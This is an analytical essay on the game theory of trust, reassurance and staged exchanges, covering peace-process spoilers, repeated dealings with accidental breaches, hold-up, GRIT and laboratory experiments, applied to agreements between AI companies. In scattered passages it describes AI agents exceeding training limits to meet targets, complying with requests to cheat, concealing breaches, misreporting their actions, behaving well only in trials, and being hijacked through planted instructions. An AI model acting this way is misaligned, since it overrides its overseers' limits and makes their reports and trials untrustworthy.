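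What the other side infers from an extremist attack depends on how strong it thinks the moderates are. If they seem able to control their extremists, an attack suggests that they chose not to, and the peace process is likely to collapse. If they seem weak, the attack is weaker evidence of their intentions. Kydd and Walter conclude that extremists are most likely to succeed when the other side believes the moderates are strong. A leader who tries to reassure a partner by appearing to be in full control may therefore make the peace process more vulnerable to such attacks.

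*Sabotaging the Peace* discusses the model in relation to the Israeli–Palestinian peace process. In the mid-1990s many Israelis doubted that the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat fully controlled his side, and expected some attacks to get through. After several attacks failed to stop the talks, the militant group Hamas sharply reduced its bombings from late 1994 until February 1996. In the model, extremists have little reason to attack when attacks don't stop the talks.

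Later events also seem to fit. In January 1996 Arafat won the Palestinian presidency by a landslide, which probably made him look stronger. A wave of suicide bombings hit Israel in February and March, and in May Israeli voters narrowly elected Benjamin Netanyahu, a critic of the peace accords.

But this is a single conflict, and other explanations are possible. For example, Hamas may have held back because it feared losing Palestinian support. It is also hard to measure how strong Israelis thought Arafat was without looking at how they reacted to the attacks, which the model is meant to explain.

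An AI agent that exceeds a training limit to meet its targets isn't trying to sabotage anything, so it has no reason to time its breach for the greatest effect. A hostile outsider might time a breach that way. *Treaty-Following AI* lists several ways third parties could hijack a state's agents, including planted instructions and forged credentials. By Kydd and Walter's logic, an outsider who wanted to wreck an agreement between two AI companies should hijack the agents of the company with the better reputation for control.

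### How far one breach should lower trust

Invented numbers make the inference easier to follow. Suppose B thinks there is a 0.6 chance that A's leaders are acting in good faith. If they are, and they have good control of their side, a breach still happens in a given period with probability 0.2. If they are acting in bad faith, the probability is 0.8. After one breach, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives a probability of good faith of

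(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 0.27.

Now suppose B knows that A's leaders are weak, so that breaches happen with probability 0.6 even under good faith. The same calculation puts the probability of good faith after a breach at 0.36 / 0.68, or about 0.53. If B will continue as long as good faith is more likely than not, one breach ends the agreement when A's leaders are strong but not when they are weak.

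| | A's leaders seem strong | A's leaders are known to be weak |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in good faith at the start | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| After one breach | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| After two breaches | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| After one period without a breach | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Chance of a breach next period, as B sees it at the start | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| The same chance after one breach | 0.64 | 0.69 |

A breach damages a weak leader's reputation for honesty less than a strong leader's, but B still expects more breaches from the weak leader. A breach by the weak leader's side hardly changes that expectation, because B already expected trouble when it signed. A known control problem therefore hurts the leader mostly before the deal, through the terms B demands, while an unexpected breach hurts the leader afterwards.

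B often won't know whether A's leaders are strong or weak. Suppose it thinks each equally likely. Before any breach, the chance that A's leaders are both sincere and in control is 0.3. After one breach it falls to about 0.11, because the breach makes B doubt both their sincerity and their control. In a later article on the strategies of terrorism, Kydd and Walter describe "spoilers" who attack to persuade the enemy that the moderates on their own side are weak and untrustworthy.

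*Treaty-Following AI* argues that outsiders will struggle to tell whether a state ordered a breach or an over-loyal AI agent committed it unasked, and might assume each time that the state ordered it. A government that wants to cheat can usually expect some of its officials to refuse or talk to the press, but a henchman agent would do neither. The article also cites experiments in which people behaved more dishonestly when they could delegate to AI agents, which complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did.

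Yet if agents are also good at hiding what they do, B learns less from both visible breaches and their absence, and would be wrong to assume the worst after every breach it sees. Suppose bad-faith leaders can conceal most of their breaches, so that B sees one with probability 0.3 instead of 0.8. A visible breach by a side with good control then lowers B's belief in good faith only from 0.6 to 0.5, because sincere leaders have visible accidents nearly as often. A period with no visible breach raises that belief to only 0.63, instead of 0.86.

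A good record also loses value when the performer changes. If A replaces the model behind its agents, B can infer A's intentions from the months without a breach, but little about how the new model will behave.

### What accidents cost in repeated dealings

Parties that deal with each other repeatedly can discourage cheating by threatening to end the relationship. An accident may also lead one of them to carry out the threat, so the harm the threat does depends on how often accidents happen.

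Suppose each side earns c in every round of cooperation. A side that cheats earns 1.5c in that round, and any breach ends relations for good, after which both earn nothing. Accidental breaches happen at rate e per round, after both sides have collected that round's c. A payment next round is worth d times the same payment today, where d is the discount factor, so if d is 0.9, it is worth 10 percent less.

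Let V be the value of the relationship to a side that intends to cooperate. That side earns c now, and with probability 1 − e the relationship survives into the next round, when it is worth V again. So

V = c + d(1 − e)V, which gives V = c / (1 − d(1 − e)).

Cheating earns 1.5c and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is therefore at least as good as cheating if V ≥ 1.5c, which simplifies to

d(1 − e) ≥ 1/3.

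Without accidents, a discount factor (d) of 1/3 is enough to sustain cooperation. If d is 0.9, cooperation survives any accident rate up to about 0.63, so accidents rarely give a patient side a reason to cheat. But 100 independent agents that each comply with probability 0.99 per round produce an accident rate of 0.634, which is slightly too high. Both sides would then do better to cheat at once, since the relationship will probably end soon.

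Accidents destroy much of the relationship's value long before that point. With d at 0.9, raising the accident rate from 0 to 0.1 reduces V from 10c to 5.3c. At that rate, the relationship lasts only ten rounds on average, even though neither side has cheated or wants to.

### Shorter punishments

Ending relations forever is harsher than necessary. Edward Green and Robert Porter studied a milder alternative in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). In their model, cartel members agree to restrict output, but each sees only the market price, not the others' output. A low price could mean that somebody cheated or that demand was weak. The firms respond to any sufficiently low price with a price war of fixed length, then resume cooperating.

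In equilibrium no firm cheats, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms know this but still fight the price wars, because cheating would be profitable without them.

The two sides in the example can do something similar by suspending cooperation for one round after any breach. If d is 0.9 and e is 0.1, the relationship is then worth 9.2c. A side that cheats earns 1.5c, waits out the suspension and resumes cooperating, for a total of 8.9c, so it does better to cooperate.

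| Accident rate e (with d = 0.9) | Value if any breach ends relations | Value with a one-round suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10c | 10c |
| 0.01 | 9.2c | 9.9c |
| 0.1 | 5.3c | 9.2c |
| 0.2 | 3.6c | 8.5c |

At an accident rate of 0.3, a one-round suspension is slightly too short to deter cheating, so the suspension has to last two rounds. Frequent accidents make the relationship less valuable, so each suspended round is a weaker penalty.

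Another approach is to forgive some breaches. Under simple reciprocity, each side copies what the other did in the previous round. If A breaches by accident, B retaliates, then A retaliates, and the two can keep alternating until another accident breaks the pattern. *Generous* reciprocity avoids this by occasionally forgiving a breach at random. In the example, with an accident rate of 0.1, B could skip the suspension after three breaches in ten, and the relationship would be worth 9.4c. If B forgave four in ten, A would gain by cheating. The choice also has to be unpredictable, since A could otherwise cheat only in the rounds that B will forgive.

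As with Fearon's gunslingers, none of this helps if a single breach gives one side a lasting lead.

### Pleading lost control

Forgiving accidental breaches rewards a party that falsely calls its cheating an accident, although punishing only deliberate breaches seems fairer. Putnam warned of this false excuse, and AI agents make it plausible.

Suppose B forgives every breach that looks accidental and ends the relationship over every breach it can prove was deliberate. With d at 0.9, the relationship is worth 10c to an honest partner. If A cheats once and blames its agents, it gains an extra 0.5c and risks losing a future worth 9c. B therefore needs to expose only about 6 percent of false excuses to make cheating unprofitable, as long as it never mistakes a real accident for cheating.

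The share of false excuses that B must expose rises quickly with what A gains from a breach. If A gained 6c from one breach instead of 1.5c, B would have to expose about 56 percent of false excuses. If A gained more than 10c, even certain exposure would not deter it. So accepting excuses may be reasonable in routine trade, where a single breach gains A little, but dangerous in an agreement about a decisive technology.

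Even 6 percent may be hard to reach if the investigators depend on the agent's own records. GPT-6.1 Astra did not always report its actions accurately, so a sincere company that relied on such a model's account could unknowingly give its partner a false explanation.

Forgiveness also weakens the reason to improve control. Suppose a company could cut its accident rate from 0.1 to 0.01. The improvement is worth 3.9c to the company if any breach ends relations, 0.7c if a breach leads to a one-round suspension, and nothing in this model if B forgives all accidents. A fixed suspension after every breach, whatever the cause, gives the company some reason to fix its agents and no reason to lie about them. But it sometimes punishes honest companies for breaches that everybody believes were accidents.

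A company that convinces B it lost control of its agents keeps its reputation for honesty, but B will expect more breaches and demand better terms next time. The company may still prefer this to being thought a cheat. If it then fixes its agents and tells B so, it can no longer use that excuse, and B will judge the next breach by the stricter standard that applies to companies that can control their agents.

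## Splitting an exchange into stages

A party that doubts the other side will perform can reduce its unrecoverable losses by giving up less at a time. Suspending cooperation after a breach limits future losses, but it does not return what the injured side has already given up. A supplier cannot restore €9,000 worth of tubing after cutting it, and an AI company cannot make a partner forget a new training method it has shown them.

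### The hold-up problem

Whoever makes an irreversible concession first loses leverage, because the other side can then demand better terms in return for doing its part. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*.

When delivery of the part in the earlier example was certain, an equal split gave a price of 60 and a gain of 20 each. This assumed that the two sides fixed the price before the buyer spent 20 on preparation. If the buyer prepares first, the 20 is gone whether or not they agree, so the buyer will pay up to the part's full value of 100. The seller's cost is 40, so an equal split now gives a price of 70. The buyer gains 10 and the seller 30. If preparation cost 35, the buyer would lose 5 by preparing first, so it would not prepare, and the two would miss a joint gain of 25.

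Agreeing on the price beforehand helps only if the seller sticks to it. If nobody can enforce that price, the seller can ask for more as soon as the buyer has prepared.

Secrecy can protect the party that invests first. Halac models long-term relationships in which one party, the principal, invests in advance. If the other party cannot see what the investment yields, the principal keeps more of the return, but the investment gives the other party less additional reason to cooperate.

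### Small steps and the last step

Schelling's remedy was to divide a large exchange into many small ones. The tubing supplier could deliver ten batches worth €900 each and wait to be paid for each one before delivering the next. It would then never have more than €900 at risk, and an owner who refused to pay for one batch would lose all the later ones.

Once the tenth and last batch arrives, the owner has no further deliveries to lose, so he may as well keep the money. A supplier who foresees this will not deliver the tenth batch. But then the owner has nothing to lose by refusing to pay for the ninth, so the supplier will not deliver that one either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier batch, so the supplier never delivers the first.

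Uncertainty about which batch will be the last can stop this unravelling. Suppose each batch is worth €1,200 to the owner and costs him €900, so he gains €300 whenever he pays for one. Refusing to pay once saves him €900, as much as he gains from three batches. If there is always at least a 75 percent chance of another batch, he can expect three or more in future and does no better by cheating.

Uncertainty about the other side's character can also encourage cooperation. *Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) cites 1982 work by David Kreps and co-authors showing that players may cooperate in a game with a known end if each thinks the other might be committed to returning cooperation. Selfish players then imitate the committed ones for a while. But a game with a known end is still poorly suited to building trust gradually, because the future is worth less after each round. The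 paper points to an earlier experiment with employers and workers in which the successful relationships had high wages and high effort from the start.

A known last stage does much less harm when the risk is involuntary defection, because the unravelling begins with someone who would choose to cheat at the end. A supplier who worries only that the owner's payment software might malfunction has no special reason to fear the tenth and last batch, since a malfunction is no more likely then.

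### Contributions to a joint project

*Joint Projects without Commitment* (Admati and Perry, 1991) studies two partners who take turns contributing to a project until they have covered its cost. Neither partner can recover a contribution or commit to making the next one. The game has only one equilibrium path, on which the partners may fail to complete a project that would benefit them both.

Suppose the project costs 100 and is worth 70 to each partner, but only once it is complete. Together they would gain 40, though neither would build it alone. If A has already paid 60, that money no longer affects either partner's decision. B would gain 30 by paying the remaining 40, but so would A, so B may prefer to wait for A to pay. If 70 next round is worth only 63 now, a partner who expects the other to finish next round will pay no more than 7 to finish immediately. A can therefore foresee that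 B will give very little help after A pays 60.

Lockwood and Thomas (2002) argue in *Gradualism and Irreversibility* that nobody contributes in such a case. They add that this result depends on the partners taking turns and may disappear if both can contribute at the same time.

Admati and Perry compare this with a *subscription game*, in which the partners pledge contributions and pay only if the pledges cover the whole cost. Each can then pledge 50 without risking money on an unfinished project, and the outcome is efficient. An escrow account works on the same principle, since it holds the money until both sides have done their part.

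A smaller commitment may also change the outcome. *Joint Projects with Commitments to the Final Step* (Samejima, 2020) lets a partner promise a fixed final payment once that payment would complete the project. Samejima argues that this offer is less generous than it looks. It also requires someone who can make a binding promise, and the signer may be unable to make one.

### Concessions that nobody can take back

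Lockwood and Thomas study a different kind of project, in which every increase in cooperation brings some benefit straight away. Two players each choose a level of cooperation in every round and can never lower it. Each player gains when the other raises its level and loses when it raises its own.

In one of their examples, a player's payoff in each round is the other player's level minus half the square of its own. The players' combined payoff is highest when both are at level 1, where each earns 0.5 per round. They cannot go straight there, because if one player moved to 1 and the other stayed at 0, the second would earn 1 in every round from then on, and the first could not lower its level again. A player can punish the other only by refusing further increases, so there must always be a further increase left to make.

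With a discount factor of 0.8, the highest levels that the players can sustain are as follows.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each player's level | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

The players keep increasing their levels forever but never reach 0.8, let alone 1. Each player values the whole path as much as earning 0.4 in every round, so they lose a fifth of what full cooperation would bring because they have to go slowly. More patient players lose less. With a discount factor of 0.95, the limit is 0.95 and the path is worth 0.475 per round.

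The players cannot reach the last stretch because the joint gain from one more increase is almost zero near level 1, while each player still saves a substantial amount by withholding its own increase. If the benefits are instead proportional to contributions up to a fixed target, sufficiently patient players can get as close to the target as they like, and less patient ones do not cooperate at all. Suppose each unit that a player contributes costs it 1 and is worth 0.75 to each player. Cooperation is then possible only if the discount factor is above 1/3. At a discount factor of 0.9, each player can contribute about 63 percent of its share at once and about 63 percent of what remains in each later round.

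Lockwood and Thomas suggest that the model fits the scrapping of fishing boats to protect a shared stock, and also disarmament, because complex weapons are hard to rebuild once destroyed. It also naturally fits two AI companies revealing technical secrets to each other. But reversible concessions can be gradual too. Governments have cut tariffs gradually in trade talks, even though they can raise them again. One explanation Lockwood and Thomas mention is that a first cut moves workers out of protected industries, so the government has less to gain from breaking the deal.

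Both players in the model fully control their own levels, so a missed increase is always deliberate. If a player could miss one by accident, refusing every further increase would be a severe response, though both sides would keep the benefit of the steps already taken.

### Starting small with an unknown partner

The concessions in these two examples start large and shrink. The order reverses when the main difficulty is that the parties do not know what kind of partner they have.

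*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models a long-term partnership in which neither partner knows which of two types the other is. One type would cooperate if it knew its partner was the same type, and the other would eventually betray anybody. The partners jointly decide how much is at stake over time, and each decides separately whether to cooperate or betray. In one equilibrium, they start small and raise the stakes as the relationship survives. Watson shows that a strong condition on renegotiation, the partners' freedom to revise their plan along the way, selects only this equilibrium.

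Watson's later *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) looks instead at the best equilibria that partners could achieve given what each privately knows. The stakes generally start small there too, but good and bad partners separate quickly, unlike in the equilibrium that renegotiation selects. Good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at first, because they can make the opening stakes tiny if they are very suspicious.

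How fast the stakes grow affects when a bad partner betrays. Suppose betrayal gains it the whole amount at stake, and a gain next round is worth 0.9 times as much as the same gain now. Ignoring what it earns by cooperating in the meantime, it will betray at once if the stakes are about to rise by less than 11 percent and wait if they are about to rise by more. At 11 percent a round, it takes 21 increases to make the stakes nine times as large. Going from a small trial to the main deal in a single step therefore gives a patient cheat a strong reason to cooperate in the trial and betray in the main deal.

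### A trial order

In the earlier market for parts, half of the sellers delivered with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, and nobody traded because the buyer could not tell the two kinds apart. Suppose the same figures describe a large order that the buyer can split into stages, with preparation costs that scale with the size of each stage. The whole order is worth 100 to the buyer, and preparation for it costs 20. A reliable seller expects to spend 36 on making it.

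The buyer first orders a tenth at a price rate of 36 for the whole, so it pays 3.6 in advance. Half of these trial orders will arrive on average, so the buyer's expected result is

0.1 × (100 × 0.5 − 20 − 36) = −0.6.

If the trial order arrives, the buyer's belief that the seller is reliable rises from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The expected performance probability is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. At that probability, the buyer can afford to order the rest at a rate of 50, from which it expects

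0.9 × (100 × 0.82 − 20 − 50) = 10.8.

The buyer gets to this stage half of the time, so its expected total is 0.5 × 10.8 − 0.6 = 4.8. If the trial fails, the buyer lowers its estimate of the probability that the seller is reliable to 0.1 and ends the trade. One reliable seller in ten fails the trial by bad luck and loses the order.

The trial produces an expected joint gain of 14.1, including the sellers' profits. If the buyer could identify the reliable sellers for free and trade only with them, the gain would be 17. Staging therefore recovers most of the gain lost to hidden information, without requiring sellers to prove their reliability in advance.

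A second trial of the same size, at the rate of 50, would make the buyer safer still.

| Buyer's plan | Buyer's expected gain | Expected joint gain | Reliable sellers dropped before the main order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial of a tenth | 4.8 | 14.1 | 10% |
| Two trials of a tenth each | 6.2 | 13.4 | 19% |

The buyer prefers two trials although they reduce the joint gain, because the reliable sellers bear the cost of being dropped.

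All this depends on the buyer being able to prepare in stages. If it had to clear its whole production line before the first tenth arrived, it would spend the full 20 at the start. Its expected total would fall from 4.8 to −4.2, so it would not order anything. The hold-up problem would also return, because the seller could ask for more after the trial, knowing that the buyer had already cleared the line.

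### The cheat who waits

The trial works because an unreliable seller in this market cannot choose to perform reliably during it. Such a seller fails to deliver nine trial orders in ten, so the buyer detects most unreliable sellers while risking only a tenth of the full order.

If the unreliable sellers are replaced with deliberate cheats, who can deliver whenever they want to, every cheat passes the trial. A cheat who keeps the first payment and delivers nothing gains 3.6. One who spends 4 on the trial order loses 0.4 on it, but can then collect 45 for the rest and deliver nothing. A reliable seller still fails the trial one time in ten, so a successful trial slightly lowers the buyer's belief that the seller is reliable, from 0.5 to 0.47. A buyer who went ahead with the main order anyway would expect to lose 19.5 overall, compared with an expected gain of 4.8 from the same plan against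 sellers who merely lacked control.

A small first stage therefore exposes a party that cannot control its performer, but does little against one that is waiting for a better time to break the agreement. For the two AI companies, a trial month of limited training could show that one company's agents ignore the limit, but it would show much less about whether the managers plan to break the agreement in the sixth month, when they are close to a decisive result.

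AI agents make it harder to distinguish sincere parties from those waiting to cheat, because an agent may behave well in a trial and then cheat in the main deal even though its managers are sincere. If the agent can tell a trial from the main deal, its good conduct in the trial may mislead its managers as well as the other side.

### When the first stage is the wrong test

In the trial-order example, the buyer does best by making the first stage as small as possible. If it orders a share f of the goods first, its expected total is 6 − 12f, which is 4.8 for a tenth and nearly 6 for a hundredth. But the formula assumes that a seller performs equally well at every order size, which may be false even if nobody intends to cheat.

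Subordinates may disobey only when the stakes are high. A research agent has no reason to exceed a training limit in a month when small runs are enough to meet its target, so its obedience that month is weak evidence of what it will do when the limit makes the target harder to meet. A better first stage would include the pressure that the performer will face later, for example by temporarily setting the limit low enough to interfere with the agent's work.

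A stage can also include too few agents to reveal the risk of a breach. If a company has 100 independent agents that each comply with probability 0.99, a trial with ten of them has about a 90 percent chance of producing no breach. Extending the agreement to the other 90 will then probably produce at least one.

Finally, the seller's operator may replace the model behind its agent after the trial order. If the buyer knows nothing about the new model, its estimate of performance falls back from 0.82 to 0.5, and at a rate of 50 it would expect to lose money on the rest of the order. A staged agreement between users of AI agents therefore needs to require a new trial after any such replacement and give the other side a way to find out about it.

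### Do people learn to start small?

Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) tested the idea in a laboratory with a *prisoners' dilemma*, a game in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Each pair played twice, with each player's 10 tokens divided between the two stages. In each stage, a player could keep the tokens or give them to the partner, who received three times as many.

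In their theory, many people are willing to cooperate if they think their partner is likely enough to do the same, and people differ in how much assurance they need. Moving tokens to the second stage makes early cooperation cheaper and gives players more reason to earn their partner's trust. Moving too many backfires because more people then cooperate in the first stage only to encourage their partner, so their cooperation reveals less about them, and defecting in the second stage becomes more tempting. In the experiment, joint earnings were highest with about a third of the stakes in the first stage and the rest in the second.

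A first stage covering a third of the exchange can be better than one covering a tenth. A very small first stage tests for a performer that fails involuntarily while putting little at risk, but people who plan to defect later can also pass it by giving up little.

In *Building rational cooperation on their own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018) let players divide the stakes between stages themselves. Before each game, both partners proposed stakes for the first stage, and a computer picked one of the two proposals at random. In two sessions, 44 people played 20 games each and never met the same partner twice. In a third session, 22 people played 40 games.

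Most players began by putting more at stake in the first stage than in the second, but over time more of them started small. In the shorter sessions, the share of players who on average started small rose from 36 percent in the first six games to 54 percent in the last six. In the longer session, it rose from 45 to 64 percent. The best division was again about one third in the first stage and two thirds in the second. The average choice moved steadily towards this division in both kinds of session, though the groups were small and some of these comparisons are statistically weak.

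Over the last ten games of the shorter sessions, players who chose their own stakes earned about 10 percent more than those in the earlier experiment, whose stakes the computer had set. Part of the reason is that they avoided bad divisions. But even when the divisions were the same, with 40 to 60 percent of the stakes in the second stage, players who chose them earned about 19 percent more. Andreoni and colleagues think that players took a partner's sensible proposal as a sign of good character. More cooperative people may also be the ones who propose such stakes, and the comparison cannot fully separate the two explanations.

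Small steps also appear to help when people contribute to a shared fund. In *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*, Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001) ran two experiments in which players could raise their contributions gradually while watching what others gave. The idea was that nobody would then have to contribute much more than the others.

### What caution costs

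Kartal and colleagues tested whether the option of starting small makes people better off than a choice between full trust and none. They ran 48 sessions with 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz. A *sender* chose how far to trust a *receiver*, who could return the trust or default. In the stepwise version, the sender could choose low, medium or high trust, or none. In the all-or-nothing version, the sender could choose only high trust or none.

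In the baseline game, a sender earned 24 by not trusting. Low trust earned 32 if the receiver returned it and 20 otherwise, while high trust earned 56 if returned and nothing otherwise. After each round, the pair had a 75 percent chance of playing another. One receiver in eight was a computer that always returned trust. The human receivers' payoffs shrank each round, so a selfish receiver would eventually default whatever the sender did.

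Between 54 and 69 percent of senders in the stepwise games opened with low trust, depending on the treatment, and many then raised it after each success and stopped after a default, as predicted. The theory also predicts that some untrustworthy receivers will honor low trust to build a reputation, then default when the sender raises it to medium. In the baseline game, human receivers honored low trust 59 percent of the time in the first round, but medium trust only 29 percent and high trust 24 percent. In a questionnaire afterwards, many receivers said they had imitated the trustworthy computer in the hope of being trusted with more.

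The next table gives joint payoffs on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 1 (the sender always trusts fully and the receiver always reciprocates).

| Treatment | Stepwise trust | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Larger losses from default | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Smaller gains from cooperation | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Smaller gains, with three receivers in eight always defaulting | 0.13 | 0.01 |

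The first and last differences are statistically significant. In the baseline game, full trust is worth the risk if the sender believes the chance that the receiver is trustworthy is above about 16 percent. Most senders in the all-or-nothing version took that risk, while those in the stepwise version spent several rounds on low stakes. In the last treatment, full trust is worth the risk only if that chance exceeds a third, and three in eight receivers were sure to default, so most senders in the all-or-nothing version chose not to trust.

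Small loans to poor borrowers may involve the same trade-off. Lenders usually start with very small loans and increase them after each repayment. Kartal and colleagues know of no field study showing that such steep schedules are best, and the first loans may be too small to help the borrower much.

Testing may also have made people less trustworthy. Receivers who got high trust in the first round tended to return it more often in the all-or-nothing game than in the stepwise one, although they faced the same payoffs. Kartal and colleagues suggest that frequent testing may signal distrust and crowd out goodwill, or may make receivers think harder about which choice earns them more.

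Almost all the defaults in these experiments were voluntary, since a human receiver could always return the money. The exceptions came from three computers that defaulted at every level of trust, and a low first stake exposes such a partner immediately. Starting small raised joint payoffs only in the one treatment that included these computers. This is consistent with small stages working best against partners who cannot perform, but it does not prove that they do, because the computers also made untrustworthy partners more common, and that alone would favour caution.

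## Concessions as evidence of good faith and of control

In the market for parts, sellers who planned to cheat also delivered the trial order, so the buyer learned almost nothing about a seller's intentions from a successful trial. A concession is evidence of good faith only if an untrustworthy party would be less likely to make it, and evidence of control only if a party without control would be less likely to carry it out.

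Suppose a manufacturer has been demanding the right to cancel any order without payment, and then withdraws the demand. A buyer who plans to cancel loses more by giving up that right than an honest buyer does, so the withdrawal is evidence that the manufacturer intends to honor its orders. But it does not show that the manufacturer can do so, because withdrawing the demand takes only a signature, and the manufacturer can sign even if it cannot stop its own purchasing agents from cancelling orders.

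Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, stresses that a show of good faith must impose a loss on a dishonest party but need not impose one on an honest party. A party *ties its hands* when it arranges to lose something if it breaks its word, so it loses nothing by keeping it. It *sinks costs* when it takes a loss whatever it does later. Yoder argues that states trying to reassure a rival usually have to sink costs, because disarming leaves even a peaceful state more exposed to third countries. Honest states may therefore make only weak gestures, which dishonest states can copy with little loss.

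### Kydd's model of reassurance

The central result of *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes Kydd's model as a two-round game, with a preliminary gesture followed by the main deal. In each round, both players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each knows whether it is trustworthy but not whether the other is.

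In the main deal, a trustworthy player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from defecting against a partner who cooperates. For an untrustworthy player, these two payoffs are swapped. Either type loses 1 by cooperating alone and gets nothing if both defect. The preliminary round has the same payoffs multiplied by α, the size of the gesture relative to the main deal.

Suppose each player thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the other is trustworthy. Without a preliminary round, a trustworthy player expects at best 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 from cooperating, so it would do better to defect. Two trustworthy players would therefore miss a deal that both want.

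The gesture solves this if only trustworthy players make it, because each player then knows what the other is before the main deal. So neither kind of player must gain by acting like the other. A trustworthy player who makes the gesture expects

0.3 × (2α + 2) − 0.7α = 0.6 − 0.1α.

A trustworthy player that holds back expects 0.3α in the first round and nothing afterwards, because its partner will think it is untrustworthy. An untrustworthy player can exploit its partner at once, with an expected payoff of 0.3 × 2α = 0.6α, or make the gesture as a disguise and cheat in the main deal, with an expected payoff of 0.3 × (α + 2) − 0.7α = 0.6 − 0.4α.

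| Size of gesture (α) | Trustworthy player makes it | Trustworthy player holds back | Untrustworthy player makes it | Untrustworthy player exploits at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 1.20 |

A gesture of 0.4 is too small to inform, because an untrustworthy player also prefers to make it. A gesture of 2 is too large for a trustworthy player to risk. Between 0.6 and 1.5, only trustworthy players make the gesture. For any level of trust t below 0.5, the workable range is

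2t ≤ α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t).

The upper limit is always above the lower one, so some suitable gesture exists however little the players trust each other. But the range can be narrow. If t is 0.1, the gesture has to be between 20 and 25 percent of the main deal, and real negotiators can rarely measure the stakes that precisely.

### A laboratory test

Yoder and Haynes tested the model with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who produced 8,046 observations. In each game, a computer paired two players, gave each one payoffs that made them either trustworthy or untrustworthy, and told them the chance that their partner was trustworthy (1/3, 1/2 or 2/3). The gesture was worth 0.2 to 2 times as much as the main deal. After the first round, the players guessed their partner's type for a small reward.

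Larger gestures were better evidence that a player was trustworthy. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60 percent of the smallest gestures and nearly 85 percent of the largest. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to cooperate in the main deal after a gesture of intermediate size, as the model predicts.

However, cooperation was much rarer than predicted. Across all levels of trust, pairs of trustworthy players cooperated in the main deal just over 40 percent of the time at the best gesture size. At the highest level of trust, cooperation peaked at 54 percent, compared with the model's prediction of 100 percent. At the lowest, 60 to 80 percent of these pairs failed to cooperate even after intermediate gestures.

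Some players were too pessimistic. In conditions where a trustworthy player would have earned more by cooperating in the first round, 43 percent of choices were to defect. Players who made this mistake also raised their trust less after seeing a partner cooperate, and guessed the partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who cooperated. Professional negotiators may do better than students. However, the software always carried out a player's choice, so nobody had to wonder whether a partner had defected by accident.

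### Osgood's GRIT

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a practical programme of reassurance long before Kydd's model. In his 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, he called it GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction. One side announces a series of concessions, invites the other to respond in kind and carries out the concessions without waiting for a treaty.

Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six of Osgood's rules. The side that begins should take larger risks only as the other side reciprocates. It should vary the kind and place of its concessions unpredictably. It must be sincere. It should publicly announce each step beforehand as part of a deliberate policy and explicitly invite the other side to reciprocate. It should continue for a considerable time even if the other side does not respond at first. Osgood also wanted steps that the other side could verify.

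The Harvard Crimson (1961) reported some early examples. The United States might withdraw from some foreign bases, or make its early-warning system work in both directions to show that it did not intend to strike first.

According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, Osgood wanted each step to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security. By Kydd's reasoning, a side that plans to cheat may also lose little by taking steps this safe. Osgood's rule about continuing without a response partly answers this, because the losses add up over a long series of steps.

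Svenn Lindskold reviewed the laboratory research on GRIT in 1978 and judged it broadly favourable. In a related experiment, people could penalise a programmed opponent, which then retaliated with an equal penalty, a 20-point penalty, a five-point penalty or none. The opponent later made a series of promises to cooperate and kept them. People who had met equal retaliation cooperated more at first than those who had met 20-point or five-point retaliation. The difference faded, presumably because the opponent did nothing when people exploited its cooperation. But an opponent that had never retaliated was not significantly less effective than one that had retaliated equally, so the experiment gives only weak support to the idea that toughness makes later concessions work better.

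### Kennedy and Gorbachev

In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Clinton St. Quarterly recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered a halt to strategic bomber production five days later, and that the two governments agreed on a hotline within ten days. A treaty banning atmospheric tests followed that year. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who called this sequence the Kennedy experiment, thought it stalled in the autumn because it was working too well. Soviet counter-offers put pressure on Washington to keep conceding, while allies objected and an election approached.

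Writers disagree about whether Kennedy was following Osgood. The Belfer Center says Kennedy knew Osgood's book. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, said he himself had heard of GRIT only much later and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Both accounts could be true. A harder problem is that the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments a few months earlier, so Khrushchev may have wanted a thaw anyway. Neither side gave up much, since the treaty still allowed underground tests.

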